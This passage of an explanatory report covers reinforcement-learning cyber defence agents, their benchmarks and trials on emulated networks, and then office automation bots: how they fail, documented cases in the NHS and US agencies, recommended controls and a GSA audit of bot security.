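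Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce better and less risky agents, as long as the agent meets the rewarded situation often enough to learn from it. A reward based only on disasters did badly, because an improving agent sees fewer disasters and so has less to learn from.

Their MiniCAGE results only partly support the claim about risk. With the sparse reward, the attacker gained root access on the factory's machines 0.33 times per game, down from 8.12 with the standard reward. However, the attacker disrupted the operational server 0.28 times per game, up from 0.03. In the worst 5% of cases, it held an average of 3.11 machines under the sparse reward and 2.02 under the standard one. A likely reason is that the sparse reward penalises a disrupted factory no more than a single compromised server, while the standard reward deducts ten points for the disruption. A factory owner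 might reasonably prefer the agent trained with the standard reward, which allowed more break-ins but fewer disruptions.

### How much a benchmark score can hide

CAGE 4, a later and more realistic contest, has five defence agents whose actions take time. Restoring a machine, for example, takes five steps. If an agent gives a new order before its last action has finished, the simulator silently discards the order. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator still deducts a point for a discarded Restore order, and that the contest's published reward tables omit this penalty.

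They demonstrated the effect on H-MARL Expert, one of the two main published defenders, by switching off its check for whether an agent was busy. Every action carried out on the network stayed the same, step for step, but the defender lost 146 more points per game than its normal loss of about 136. Two defenders can therefore protect a network equally well and receive very different scores.

Chance could also make two runs of the same defender differ by as much as 14.9 points, while only 4.65 points separated first and second place in the contest. Changing the attacker's behaviour had a far larger effect. When Rice and colleagues made the scripted attacker concentrate on causing damage, both defenders lost about six times as many points.

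KEEP, the other main defender, had a reported precision of 45.6%, the share of its restores that were correct by its designers' criterion. A company would be unlikely to accept a tool that wiped and rebuilt healthy machines more often than infected ones.

### What separates a simulator from a real network

In November 2025, a workshop on training environments for defence agents brought together 25 specialists from universities, companies and governments. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) divides the gap they discussed, between training environments and real networks, into two parts. The "virtualisation gap" is the difference between simulated machines, users and attackers and real ones. The "modelling gap" comes from turning network defence into a game with observations, actions, steps and rewards, so it would remain even if a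 perfect copy of a company's network closed the virtualisation gap.

Most simulated attackers follow a fixed script, so an agent can learn to beat the script without learning to defend a network. If the simulation has no realistic users, the agent can also learn a defence that would stop people from working. Hicks and colleagues recommend varied attackers that change strategy, and attackers that learn alongside the defender.

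**Observations** in a simulator can include facts that no real tool could supply, such as a reliable flag for each compromised machine. The workshop called these "magic" observations. An agent that depends on them will fail on a network where it has only alerts, many of them false.

Time is harder to represent, because real attackers do not wait for the defender to move. In a 50-machine Yawning Titan network, Bates and colleagues found that agents with the best reward held the attacker to an average of 0.9 machines when the attacker always moved first in each step. When the order varied unpredictably, the average rose to 18. Games also end after a fixed number of steps, so an agent has no reason to prepare for anything later, but real intruders often stay hidden for weeks.

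Changes in network size are a more practical obstacle. Companies add and remove machines all the time, but a typical agent has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. If someone added one laptop to the CAGE 2 network, the agent would need 56 bits of input instead of 52 and 156 actions instead of 145, so its designers would have to rebuild and retrain it.

*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and Bull, 2025) proposes a way for one agent to defend networks of different sizes. Software represents the network as a graph and condenses it into 70 numbers, however many machines there are. The agent then chooses among five general actions, such as "re-image the most compromised host", and ordinary code picks the machine. In CAGE 4, a single trained agent could defend parts of the network with different sizes and layouts. However, the agent has coarser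 control, since it cannot decide to spare a particular server.

### Trials outside the simulator

No published trial appears to have put one of these agents in charge of a company's live network. The closest evidence comes from emulated networks, which run real operating systems and applications on virtual machines. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) cites an early test in which agents trained in CybORG succeeded 66% of the time on a matching emulated network.

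*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* reports the most informative trial. Researchers in Sweden trained agents in a simulator and then moved them to a practice network of 37 virtual machines, with simulated employees who sent email and opened files. An automated attacker had two hours to break in, and the defender could shut machines down or cut them off from other parts of the network. The researchers scored the defence on the damage from the attack combined with the disruption from the defender's own actions. They ran 134 of these episodes and gave the same task to five people experienced in reading security logs.

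The table gives average costs with simulated employees present, so lower is better. The "focused" attacker took the fastest route to a payroll server, and the "exploring" attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Defender | Focused attacker: total cost | Of which disruption | Exploring attacker: total cost | Of which disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2,883 | 0 | 10,875 | 0 |
| Fixed rule that acts on every alert | 9,525 | 8,046 | 12,157 | 10,107 |
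| Agent trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 11,770 | 14,270 | 12,456 |
| Agent trained with some false and missed alerts | 5,812 | 4,157 | 8,597 | 5,565 |
| People | 2,956 | 815 | 2,875 | 1,069 |

Against the focused attacker, every automated defender scored worse than doing nothing, because the agents disrupted so much legitimate work. They did stop attacks, and they let this attacker do less damage than the human defenders did. But despite their training, they still faced the base-rate problem. When simulated employees were active, each kind of attack signal had on average a 3.3% chance of appearing falsely at each 30-second check, or about eight times in two hours.

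The results depend on the weight given to disruption. If damage from the focused attacker had been penalised about 30% more heavily, an agent could have scored better than doing nothing. Five people are too few for a precise comparison, but their average penalty against the exploring attacker was a third of the best agent's.

Of the two trained agents, the one whose simulator included a 1% rate of false and missed alerts had less than half the other's total cost against the focused attacker. This fairly simple change to the training closed a large part of the gap, so more realistic alerts might close more of it.

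Du and Kiekintveld trained their agent directly on an emulated network of eight machines, so it did not have to be transferred from a simulator. Real actions are slow, so the agent also learned a model of how the network behaves and practised inside it. After three days of training, it incurred about half the losses of two standard methods. Du and Kiekintveld call this an "operational network", but it had no real users, and its two attackers were simulated and followed scripts. Training the same way inside a company would mean isolating and rebooting machines that people were using so that the agent could learn the effects.

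Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has funded work on military systems. *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* describes how QinetiQ, as independent evaluator, moved the best agent from a simulator called PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a more realistic environment. QinetiQ measured whether the network's users could still carry out their missions, including when there was no attack and the agent could only do harm. This is a better test than a game score, but the article gives no numerical results. It reports that differences in configuration between the two environments affected the agent, and that more varied training could help. Hicks and colleagues describe the transfer as a partial success that took a lot of engineering. Frazer-Nash Consultancy (2025), which led the research, also reports a demonstration on a representative military industrial control system.

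In 2023, CSET's *Summary of Autonomous Cyber Defense* described these agents as "still rudimentary" and recommended setting thresholds for authorising their use. The agents have since progressed from simulators to emulated networks with dozens of machines, but they are not ready to act without approval on a network that people depend on. The Swedish researchers reach a similar conclusion about their own agents, mainly because of false alerts.

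A useful next step would be to run an agent on a company's real alerts in an audit mode like the one Microsoft uses for new detectors. This would measure the agent's precision on real users at almost no risk to them. Emulated networks would still be necessary to test how an attacker reacts to the agent's moves, which an audit could not show.

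## How software bots do office work and how they fail

Many organisations already depend on office bots, which are much simpler than trained defence agents. The Barking and Dagenham Post reported in 2022 that Britain's health service had more than 77 bots, about half of them in finance and accounting. KL, the association of Danish municipalities, points out that bots can work 24 hours a day and that several can run in parallel.

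### One night's invoices

Suppose a scheduler triggers the invoice bot at ten in the evening, and the bot runs unattended overnight. The day's invoices are in a work queue, a list that gives each item a status such as "new", "in progress", "done" or "failed". The bot takes the first new invoice and marks it "in progress" so that a second copy of the bot does not enter it too.

The bot then signs in with the username and password of its bot account. ISACA, a professional body for technology auditors, advises giving every bot its own login so that staff can trace what it did.

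Next, the bot has to find the right box on the screen. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Five Robotic Process Automation Risks to Avoid* traces the technique to software testing, where programs tap and swipe through an application as a user would. A designer either records a person doing the task or writes a script, without changing the application. The crudest recordings store a position on the screen, and the bot clicks there whatever the screen shows. Other bots search for a picture of the button. A more reliable method is to use a selector, which identifies the box by its place in the application's own structure, for example "the text box named InvoiceAmount in the window New Invoice". A selector still works if the window moves, but not if a developer renames the box.

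The bot then applies its business rules. For example, it might enter the invoice if the supplier is on the approved list, the purchase order matches and the amount is below €5,000, and otherwise leave it for a clerk. To enter the invoice, the bot types in the details and presses "save". A careful designer also makes the bot read the saved record back and compare it with the original.

Invoices that the bot cannot process go to an exception queue for staff to handle in the morning. Designers usually separate business exceptions, such as a missing purchase order, from system exceptions, such as an application that has stopped responding. Retrying may work if an application has stopped responding, but not if a purchase order is missing.

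Throughout the night the bot logs each step, with the time and the result. The log records only whether a step ran, so an invoice that the bot saved with the wrong amount still appears as "done".

### Screens and programming interfaces

Many applications also have an application programming interface (API), a set of requests through which another program can read or change their data. A bot using the API sends a message that labels 1,250.00 as the amount of a particular invoice, rather than finding a box on the screen and typing the number into it. The application replies with a confirmation or an error code. Rearranging the screen does not affect this exchange, and the reply is better evidence that the change went through than a page that seems to have loaded.

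Organisations still use bots that work through screens because old applications often have no API, and because a direct link takes developers' time and sometimes another company's consent. Russ Felker, chief technology officer of the logistics company GlobalTranz, says in TechTarget's *Top 10 causes of RPA failures and how to avoid them* that bots let the company automate quickly but scaled poorly as they moved more data more often. His team considered giving the bots more computing power and moving less data, and eventually replaced some of them with direct links between systems.

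Software that uses an API doesn't have to find the right box on the screen, but an API doesn't correct a wrong rule. If the software calculates the wrong amount, it will enter that amount in the ledger whether it uses the API or the screen.

### What goes wrong at each step

Screens change often, and the effect on a bot depends on how it locates each box. Suppose the supplier of the accounting application adds a "discount" box above the amount. A bot that looks for the amount box by name still finds it, but if the supplier has also renamed that box, the bot stops. A bot that looks for the third box on the page now types the amount into the discount box, and if the application accepts the number, the bot moves on to the next invoice.

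The consultancy EY therefore recommends that RPA teams be told about interface changes in time to update their bots. That works inside one organisation, but other companies have no duty to give notice. GlobalTranz wanted bots to collect proof-of-delivery documents from outside firms and found that the documents were not always in the same place, layout or order.

Unexpected data can cause harm even when the screens a bot uses haven't changed. EY describes an investment bank whose bot emailed customers to confirm the day's trades even though their email address fields were empty. EY blames poor testing. With a check for missing addresses, the bot would have sent those confirmations to the exception queue.

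Data can also look valid field by field but make no sense as a whole. According to Radical Compliance's *Lessons From Robinhood*, the US brokerage regulator FINRA found that "option account approval bots" at the trading company Robinhood could approve customers under 21 who claimed three years' experience of trading options, which meant they would have started as minors. The bots considered only the latest information, so a rejected customer could change the answers and get approval a few minutes later. The bots seem to have been automated approval software, not RPA, but an RPA bot with the same rules would have made the same decisions.

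A business rule can go out of date while the screens, data and login stay the same. In Australia, automated systems went on cancelling jobseekers' payments after the law had changed. *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’*, an article in the left-wing newspaper Green Left, reports that the government took three years to apply the new law, and that the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that payments were cancelled without considering the jobseeker's circumstances. The department paused the cancellations in September 2024, but another IT error then caused 45 more. The Australian news site The Point also describes the cancellations as unlawful. This was an automated decision system, not RPA, but both share the weakness that software applies the old rule until someone changes it, whereas a clerk who has heard about the new law might ask a manager.

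A bot that retries after a delay can pay the same invoice twice. Suppose it presses "pay" and the bank's application makes the payment, but the confirmation page takes too long to load. The bot treats this as a system exception, returns the invoice to the queue and later pays it again. It cannot tell a failed payment from a successful one with a missing confirmation, because the page fails to load in both cases. The designer can make the bot search recent payments before it retries, though a payment still in progress may not appear there. Many payment APIs offer a better solution, in which the software attaches a unique reference to each request and the bank's system ignores a second request with the same reference.

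An expired password usually stops the bot at the sign-in page. ISACA recommends changing bots' passwords frequently, which is sound security but makes this kind of failure more likely. If someone changes the password in the company's directory but forgets to update the bot's stored copy, the bot will fail the next time it tries to sign in. Automatic retries may then lock the account. If several bots share the login, a practice ISACA lists among the most common mistakes, they will all stop.

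Exceptions help only if somebody reads them. The Health Informatics Service (2025), an NHS technology provider, reports that its bot for moving new referrals into electronic patient records handles 250 a day on average, saves staff up to 150 hours a week, and fails on fewer than 2% of referrals. That leaves up to five a day, which one member of staff can easily handle, but a task this small could be forgotten when that person changes jobs. If that happened, up to 150 patients could be waiting after a month for appointments that nobody was arranging.

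Morrison Foerster's *Automated System Monitoring Failures Lead to $1 Million FINRA Fine* draws a similar lesson from the case of the broker Velocity Clearing, whose system monitored trades and was not RPA. The law firm advises that the staff who receive the system's output need the skill and time to deal with it. This advice also applies to exception queues in RPA.

### Why a wrong record is worse than a stopped bot

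Some of these faults stop the bot, and others let it keep running and write wrong records. If the invoice bot stops, a backlog builds up, which can be expensive, particularly on payday. But the records already in the ledger are still correct, somebody will usually notice that the work has not arrived, and staff can enter urgent invoices by hand.

If a bot enters wrong data but keeps running, it appears to be working normally, because the work queue empties and the log fills with completed items. Meanwhile, other people and programs use the wrong records. For example, the company may pay a supplier too much and include the payment in its monthly accounts, which a manager then uses to set a budget. Correcting the original record later does not correct the payment, the accounts or the budget.

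The number of wrong records also grows much faster than it would with a person. Suppose a bot handles 1,000 records an hour around the clock, and a fault affects 2% of them. If someone finds the fault after a week, which is 168 hours, the damage is:

1,000 × 168 × 0.02 = 3,360 wrong records

A clerk with the same fault, working through 20 records an hour for a 40-hour week, produces:

20 × 40 × 0.02 = 16 wrong records

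The bot makes as many mistakes per task as the clerk, but it works 50 times as fast and for 4.2 times as many hours, so it makes 210 times as many mistakes overall.

The bot also does 210 times as much work as one clerk, so it might be fairer to compare it with 210 clerks. If they all made the same mistake, they would also spoil 3,360 records. But 210 people would hardly ever make the same mistake unless they had all followed the same bad instruction, and even then one of them would probably question it.

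If staff discovered the problem after one hour, the bot would have spoiled only 20 records, compared with 480 after one day. Correcting the full 3,360 at ten minutes each would take one person 14 working weeks, assuming staff know which records are wrong. If the log does not identify them, staff may have to check all 168,000.

A thousand records an hour is fast for one bot working through screens, because it leaves only 3.6 seconds per record. The NHS referral bot, which handles 250 a day, would spoil 35 records in a week with the same fault. The harm also depends on what the records contain, and 35 lost hospital referrals could easily do more harm than 3,360 misspelt street names.

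### Interviews at one large company

The calculation assumes that somebody eventually looks at the bot's work, which requires knowing that the bot exists. Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Robotic Process Automation (RPA)*, found that this knowledge can be missing. Accounting Today reports that they interviewed 26 people involved with RPA at one Fortune 500 company. They then asked the company's external auditors, 16 chief audit executives and 22 technology audit specialists to review the findings.

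Several interviewees said the company could not track all its bots because people had set some up without registering them with the IT department. One leader knew of 185 and conceded that there could be more. Another participant said the external auditor had found bots that were material to the audit but unknown to the financial reporting team. This happened because people outside the IT department can build a bot quickly and cheaply, which is one of RPA's main attractions. The people who run an unregistered bot are also unlikely to be warned about a changed screen or policy, because nobody knows who they are.

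The interviewees disagreed about the remedy. Some wanted every bot to go through a full development process that met all standards, while others wanted leaner rules that gave departments more freedom. Stricter control also adds costs, and the study found that companies tend to underestimate the true cost of RPA because monitoring, security and independent testing of financial controls can use up part of the savings.

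Another complaint was that bots can keep a bad process in use. One leader compared RPA to a drug that relieves pain without treating its cause. A company that uses a bot to copy figures between two badly matched systems has less reason to replace them.

Eulerich and colleagues also identified a loss of process knowledge. Staff who no longer do a task may forget how it works, and the people who built or managed the bot may leave without documenting it. This makes the other failures harder to handle. When a bot stops, staff usually have to do the work by hand, which requires someone who remembers how. People who know roughly what the figures should look like are also the most likely to notice when a bot writes wrong records.

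The evidence is good for showing that these problems occur, and the reviews by outside auditors suggest that they are familiar elsewhere. It cannot show how common they are, since the interviews covered one company. (The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* says that the interviewees came from various companies, which conflicts with Accounting Today's more detailed account.)

### The patients who fell off a waiting list

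One of the clearest documented failures of RPA itself happened at Barking, Havering and Redbridge University Hospitals NHS Trust, which runs two hospitals in east London. During the pandemic the trust had praised its bots in *Robotics automation hailed a “game changer” for Outpatients department*. The bots extracted referrals from the NHS e-Referral Service, the national system family doctors use to refer patients to specialists.

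In April 2022 the trust announced that patients had disappeared from one of its lists before anyone had seen them. Trainer (2022), in *Stakeholder update from Chief Executive Matthew Trainer*, apologised for a "computer error" that had raised the number of people waiting by about 1,800, from 61,400 to 63,200. Around 600 of them had waited more than a year, including about 200 who had waited more than two. They needed routine appointments in gynaecology, neurology, neurosurgery and ophthalmology.

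The announcement did not mention RPA. The Barking and Dagenham Post later obtained minutes of the trust's internal working group through a freedom of information request. An automated process removed patients from the national list after 180 days if the hospital had no appointment to offer. This had already happened to more than 200 of the trust's patients in April 2019. In response, the trust built another bot, which one person oversaw, to move deleted patients back onto the right list.

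By 2022 the person responsible for monitoring the bots had moved to another role, and nobody had taken over. The RPA steering group no longer existed. Staff had updated various waiting lists without updating the bot. Blue Prism, which supplied the RPA software, found in its own review that the bots were running out of memory. One member of staff also suspected the recent renaming of the hospital's computer system, which would have changed the screen.

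Details in the newspaper's report suggest that the national system removed the patients, as it had done before, and the bot failed to put them back. The newspaper itself wrote that a robot had removed them, and the minutes as reported do not show which account is correct. If the national system removed them, the case is an exception to the idea that it is safer for a bot to fail by stopping. A bot that corrects another system's errors does harm by doing nothing, and no backlog appears to alert anyone.

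The case also fits the complaint about treating the pain instead of the cause. NHS Digital, which ran the national list, had known about the 180-day deletions since at least 2017 and had no plans to change the rule. BHRUT's *Chief Executive's Board report* (2022) says that the trust cut the number of people waiting more than two years from 218 to three within two months, and that those three had chosen to delay their treatment.

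### Eight thousand flawed decisions on veterans' benefits

A much larger failure occurred at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), in a system that is not RPA. VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) examined software that handles claims from the families of veterans who died because of their military service. The software extracts data from scanned documents and applies fixed rules. If a claim satisfies the rules, the software can grant a monthly payment and produce the decision letter without human involvement. Staff handle the claims it cannot grant.

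The department's inspectors examined 160 of these grants. From this sample, they estimated that at least 8,000 of about 8,100 automated grants in the year to August 2024 had at least one legal or procedural deficiency.

Despite this high failure rate, the available evidence supported most of the grants. The most common faults were in the documents. Decisions left out evidence that the law requires them to list, and letters omitted findings in the family's favour, which normally bind later decision-makers. At least 7,900 decisions also lacked the long explanation that the department's manual required at the time. Human claims processors often gave the short explanation too, and the department dropped the requirement in March 2025, after the inspectors raised the issue.

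Payment errors were much rarer, affecting at least 2% of the grants and totaling at least $2.7 million. In some cases the software had granted a benefit for a death unrelated to military service, or had not verified that the claimant was eligible.

An analyst had reported in April 2020, the month before the department began phasing in the automation, that the decisions listed only the death certificate as evidence. Staff closed the report that month without changing anything because they thought the letter and the decision together met the legal requirement. The inspectors disagreed, and found similar errors in decisions from autumn 2025. This fault had lasted more than five years, compared with one week in the calculation above.

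Routine quality checks did not correct the problem because the checklist for automated claims concentrated on whether the software had extracted the data correctly, followed its rules and reached the right outcome. Software that followed an incomplete rule would therefore pass. In July 2026, VA OIG closed its recommendation to revise the checklist, but its main recommendation, to make the decisions and letters comply with the law, remained open.

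### How often bots fail

The best-known statistic about RPA failure, that 30 to 50% of initial projects fail, comes from EY, which advises companies on such projects. It counts failed projects, not operational errors. A project can fail because it saved less money than its sponsors had hoped, even if the bot never entered a wrong figure, and a project can count as a success while its bot makes mistakes that nobody has found. Lauren Lang of the consultancy Protiviti told TechTarget that failed implementations differ from failed automated processes, and that most of the failures Lang had encountered centred on unrealistic expectations.

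The NHS referral bot's exception rate of less than 2% is closer to what an operations manager needs, but it counts referrals the bot could not complete and would normally leave out those it completed wrongly. In their laboratory comparison, Schulz and colleagues checked whether decisions were right, and their scripted bot was wrong on 1.1% of the listed exams. The bot did one well-defined task on a stable website, so the rate could be quite different elsewhere.

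People make mistakes too, sometimes at far higher rates. SSA OIG's *Employees Did not Accurately Process 38 Percent of Critical Payments* (2026) found that staff at the US Social Security Administration processed about 44,000 critical payments accurately and about 27,000 inaccurately in the 2023 financial year. These payments are for urgent or special situations, so they are probably harder to get right than a routine invoice. Still, an organisation should measure how accurately its staff do a task before it assumes that moving the task from a faulty bot to them will reduce errors.

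## Controls on bots and what audits found

The east London hospital trust had someone monitoring its waiting-list bot, but that person changed jobs and nobody took over. Controls are routine checks and restrictions that organisations use to prevent such failures or catch them early. Accountants have written much of the guidance on controls for bots, because bots often handle money. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024) lists 14 controls and builds on the interviews at the Fortune 500 company. It was commissioned by COSO, a body sponsored by five associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. *How do you audit a robot?*, from the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW), lists seven risks for internal auditors to examine. US agencies also have *Creating a Robust Controls System for RPA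 Programs* (2020), from the Federal RPA Community of Practice.

All three guides rest on professional experience. Practitioners were asked for feedback on the list in the COSO guidance, but none of the guides compares error rates with and without a control. Their advice is therefore best judged by which failure each control would catch.

### Before a bot starts work

Every bot needs a named owner, so that somebody is responsible when its exception queue fills up or a policy changes. In the COSO guidance, Eulerich and colleagues recommend keeping a central register of each bot's purpose, location, version and assigned responsibilities, and regularly comparing it with the bots that are running. Without that comparison, the register lists only the bots that somebody chose to report. The comparison should also confirm that each owner still has the same job, which would have caught the problem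 at the hospital trust.

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task requires. An invoice bot needs to create invoices but not to change a supplier's bank details. If its account cannot change them, neither a faulty rule nor a thief with the bot's password can redirect payments that way.

*Robotic Process Automation (RPA) Security* (2023) is the bot policy of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages buildings and purchasing for the US government. To help set permissions, the project team records a video of the bot at work and exports its steps. For higher-risk unattended bots, a security officer uses both to correct the list of permissions. The policy also lets several bots share an account if they need the same permissions, which makes it harder to trace a wrong record to one bot.

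Having different people build and approve a bot guards against fraud and oversights. One employee can build, test and run a bot within days, and could add a payment to a friend's company without anyone else reading the steps. Under the procedure that the Federal RPA Community of Practice recommends, a developer builds the bot and tests it with a second person. The person who used to do the task then checks the results, and an administrator who cannot edit the code puts the bot into live use. The check by the person who used to do the task is probably the most useful step in ordinary cases. Someone who used to confirm trades by hand would know that some customers have no email address on file, which the investment bank's developers apparently did not consider.

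ICAEW also recommends a parallel run, in which staff and the bot do the same work and somebody compares the results. This catches rules that the developer misunderstood, but only if cases that expose the mistake come up during the trial, so a trial in March will not test the year-end procedure.

A bot that passed every test can still fail when a supplier updates the application it uses. The federal guide advises RPA teams to get advance notice from the application's owners, through a written agreement if necessary, and to test a corrected bot before the update goes live. ICAEW asks who is accountable for deciding that a bot needs to change, since a new business rule triggers no technical warning. The regular functional tests in the COSO guidance are a useful second defence when no notice comes. For example, the invoice bot could enter one known invoice in a test copy of the application each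 evening before processing real ones.

### While it runs

Reconciliation means comparing totals from two sources that ought to agree. For the invoice bot, the simplest version is a count:

invoices received = invoices entered + invoices in the exception queue

If the mailbox received 400 invoices, the ledger has 385 new ones and the queue holds 12, then three are missing. If the ledger and queue together have more invoices than the mailbox received, the bot has probably entered something twice. Staff at the hospital trust could have done the same check by comparing the number of patients deleted from the national list with the number the bot had put back on the trust's own list. This would probably have revealed the failure within a day, whatever its cause.

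Adding up the amounts as well catches some wrong values, but only if the second total does not come from the bot. If the bot misreads €1,250.00 as €125,000, the total of the amounts it read from the scans will still match the ledger, because both contain the error. The supplier's monthly statement would not match. Even an independent total will miss an invoice entered under the wrong supplier. The three guides have little on reconciling a bot's work. The federal guide comes closest, with a request that teams record the expected output or batch size of each run.

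An activity baseline describes how a bot normally behaves, such as how long it runs and how many records it reads and changes. Monitoring software compares each run with the baseline and raises an alert if the difference is too large. Eulerich and colleagues give the example of a bot that exceeds its allotted time by a set percentage. A baseline should catch a bot deleting far more records than usual, or an intruder using the bot's account to copy a whole database. It would miss a bot that handles its usual 1,000 records an hour and gets 2% of them wrong.

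An alert sent overnight does not stop the bot, so ICAEW advises auditors to test "kill-switches" as well as alerts. The federal guide suggests coding fail-safes into the bot. For example, a bot that normally changes 1,000 records a night could stop after 1,500 and wait for its owner. Legitimate month-end work would sometimes trigger that limit, but the delay would seldom matter.

Reading the logs catches problems that develop gradually, such as a growing number of retries or runs at unexpected times. It rarely catches wrong records, because the log marks them as "done" like any others. Weekly reviews suit slow or low-risk bots better than fast ones. ICAEW also recommends that auditors check that somebody deals promptly with the exceptions a bot sets aside, and that they look through complaints for patterns that point to a bot. Complaints come late, but they can reveal errors that the log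 does not.

### After it retires

When an organisation stops using a bot, the bot's account may still work, and the people who built or ran it may still have access to the data it used. An intruder could use the account without disrupting anyone's work, and a former operator could look up personal records they no longer need to see. Removing this access takes little work, but the guides barely cover it. ICAEW recommends periodic assessments of whether to retire a bot, and the COSO checklist includes a check that somebody regularly reviews access permissions, but neither describes the steps for shutting a bot down.

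### The audit at the General Services Administration

GSA started using bots in 2018 and had 119 active and 24 retired bots by December 2022. The GSA Office of Inspector General audited the programme's security between October 2022 and March 2024. GSA's 2020 policy already contained many of the controls described above, so the auditors could test whether staff followed them. GSA issued a revised policy in February 2023, during the audit.

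| Requirement in the 2020 policy | What the inspectors found | What the 2023 policy required |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor each bot against a baseline of normal activity | GSA never built the ability to do this | Developers describe an unattended bot's expected behaviour "where possible and practical" |
| Custodians, who run the bots, review the logs weekly | Nobody had given custodians access to the logs | No weekly review |
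| Review each bot's security and activity every year | GSA did not complete the reviews | A yearly review of privacy documents, and a review of each bot when the whole platform's approval expires |
| Update the security plan of every system that bots use | None of the 16 plans examined met the requirement | Updates became "suggested actions" |

The inspectors say the annual reviews were eliminated. The GSA policy still has a heading for them, but the text under it requires much less than before.

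A system security plan describes how an organisation protects a computer system and what connects to it. The inspectors chose 20 bots, which used 16 of the 21 GSA systems that bots worked in. Seven of the 16 plans did not mention bots, and ten did not list and authorise bot accounts. An engineer who relied on one of these plans before changing an application would not have known which bots to test. The inspectors selected the bots by judgement, so their results cannot be extended to the other five systems. The policy's version history shows that in March 2020 GSA had dropped the requirement to update plans for "simple", lower-risk bots, so some of the 16 plans may have been partly exempt, a possibility the inspectors do not discuss.

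The results for retired bots were worse. GSA failed to remove access within 14 days for 55 of the 56 custodians assigned to the 24 retired bots. Two custodians of a bot that had handled social security numbers kept their access for more than four months after it was retired, and seven custodians of another bot with similar data kept theirs for almost ten months. Eight people still had access when the inspectors checked, and managers then removed it promptly. The 13 developers who had worked on the retired bots still had access to all of them and to the systems and data behind them. The programme's director explained that managers had not considered how to retire bots when they set the programme up.

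GSA objected that its 14-day rule covers only telling the account managers that somebody no longer needs access, and that it disables retired bots promptly. GSA seems to be right about the rule's wording, since the inspectors describe it the same way elsewhere in their report, but that does not excuse a ten-month delay. Disabling a bot also does not stop its former operators from signing in to the systems it used. In June 2023, managers introduced a 30-day limit for removing custodians' access, but it did not apply to developers.

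### Were the rules unrealistic?

Managers and staff told the inspectors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. The manager responsible for the security of GSA's RPA systems said they would remove or modify the requirements instead of complying, and the agency's chief information security officer approved the revised policy. The same manager argued that each system's staff should decide whether its security plan needed an update.

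The inspectors answered that GSA had weakened its controls in reaction to the audit, without comprehensively assessing what the programme needed. They recommended that GSA carry out that assessment and then enforce the resulting rules.

The managers had a point about the policy as written, because custodians cannot review logs they are unable to open. A rule that nobody follows can also do harm if other departments rely on it. But the remedy for the log reviews was to give custodians access, and the work involved would have been modest. Suppose each review took 15 minutes, an assumption made only for illustration:

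119 bots × 52 weeks × 0.25 hours ≈ 1,550 hours a year

GSA said its bots saved more than 240,000 hours a year. The reviews would have taken less than 1% of that time. If the true saving were a tenth as large, they would still have taken only about 6%. Baseline monitoring is harder to judge because GSA would have had to build or buy it, and the inspectors don't estimate the cost.

GSA's managers probably knew that the bots needed monitoring. The Federal RPA Community of Practice had recommended robust monitoring and error logs in June 2020. GSA's chief financial officer at the time, whose office built bots for most of the agency, chaired the group.

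In its formal response, GSA accepted all seven recommendations but not the whole finding. It said its controls made it "technically impossible" for a bot to wrongly delete thousands of records before the agency noticed. The inspectors replied that their warning described a general risk of RPA and was not an audit finding, so the audit does not settle whether GSA's claim is true. GSA also said that a bot could delete or overwrite data only if programmed to do so, which is weak reassurance because a bot programmed to overwrite records can overwrite the wrong ones.

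The audit is strong evidence that written controls can be missing in practice, even at an agency that advised others on them. The inspectors reported no case of a bot spoiling records or of anyone misusing old access, but GSA had fewer ways to detect such cases because it did no baseline monitoring or log reviews.

Progress since then has been slow. GSA's *Administrator's Semiannual Management Report to Congress* (2026) lists four of the seven recommendations as still open on 31 March 2026, and GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026) lists the same four. GSA had closed the recommendations to consider bots in security plans when it approves a new one and to create a process for removing access. It had not yet reassessed whether its monitoring controls work, set up a way to enforce the policy, or reviewed the plans of systems that bots already use.

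GSA moved the deadline for the four from July 2025 to 31 August 2026. GSA OIG's *Audit Reports* show no follow-up on bot security between late August and 10 November 2026, so it is unclear whether GSA met the new deadline.

### The 240,000 hours

In its financial report for 2020, the US General Services Administration (GSA) said that more than 70 bots saved it 240,000 working hours a year, roughly the hours of 115 full-time employees. Its inspector general audited this claim and, in November 2023, called it "inaccurate and unreliable" because GSA had not checked the savings with the people who used the bots. GSA had not tracked what the bots cost either, so it could not tell whether they saved money.

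Measuring a bot's savings properly is also a way to find its errors. Suppose a bot takes over a task that used to need ten hours a week, and staff now spend four hours a week correcting its output. An agency that bases its estimate only on the old task will overstate the saving as ten hours and miss the errors. If it asks the staff, it will learn that the bot saves six hours and that its mistakes take the other four to correct.

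The inspectors recommended a performance evaluation for the bots, with measures an auditor could check, and a record of each bot's development cost. GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (June 2026) concluded that GSA had taken appropriate action and needed to do nothing more. The reviewers met managers, examined documents and did limited testing of the new procedures. Their review is evidence that GSA now has a way to measure savings, but it gives no new figure for the hours the bots save.

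### Does central control reduce failures?

Many organisations give one team, often called a centre of excellence, authority over all their bots. Supporters usually argue that departments acting alone create unregistered bots of uneven quality, while critics usually object that a central team makes everyone wait.

Cascais Brás, Pereira and colleagues (2025) reviewed 155 publications, selected from more than 21,000 search results, and interviewed 31 people for *Balancing Business, IT, and Human Capital*. The publications describe the same trade-off. Central teams limit unofficial bots but can become bottlenecks, while independent departments work more flexibly but struggle to keep common standards. In a third, federated arrangement, a central team sets the rules and departments build bots within them.

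All 31 interviewees thought that business and IT staff should work together on bots, and that problems could arise if either side designed a process alone. All but one opposed giving everyone on a project the same permissions. Some mentioned that selecting the wrong environment, for example by running a test in the live system, can cause unauthorised transactions. That is a good reason to keep the people who build bots out of live systems, even if nobody suspects them of fraud.

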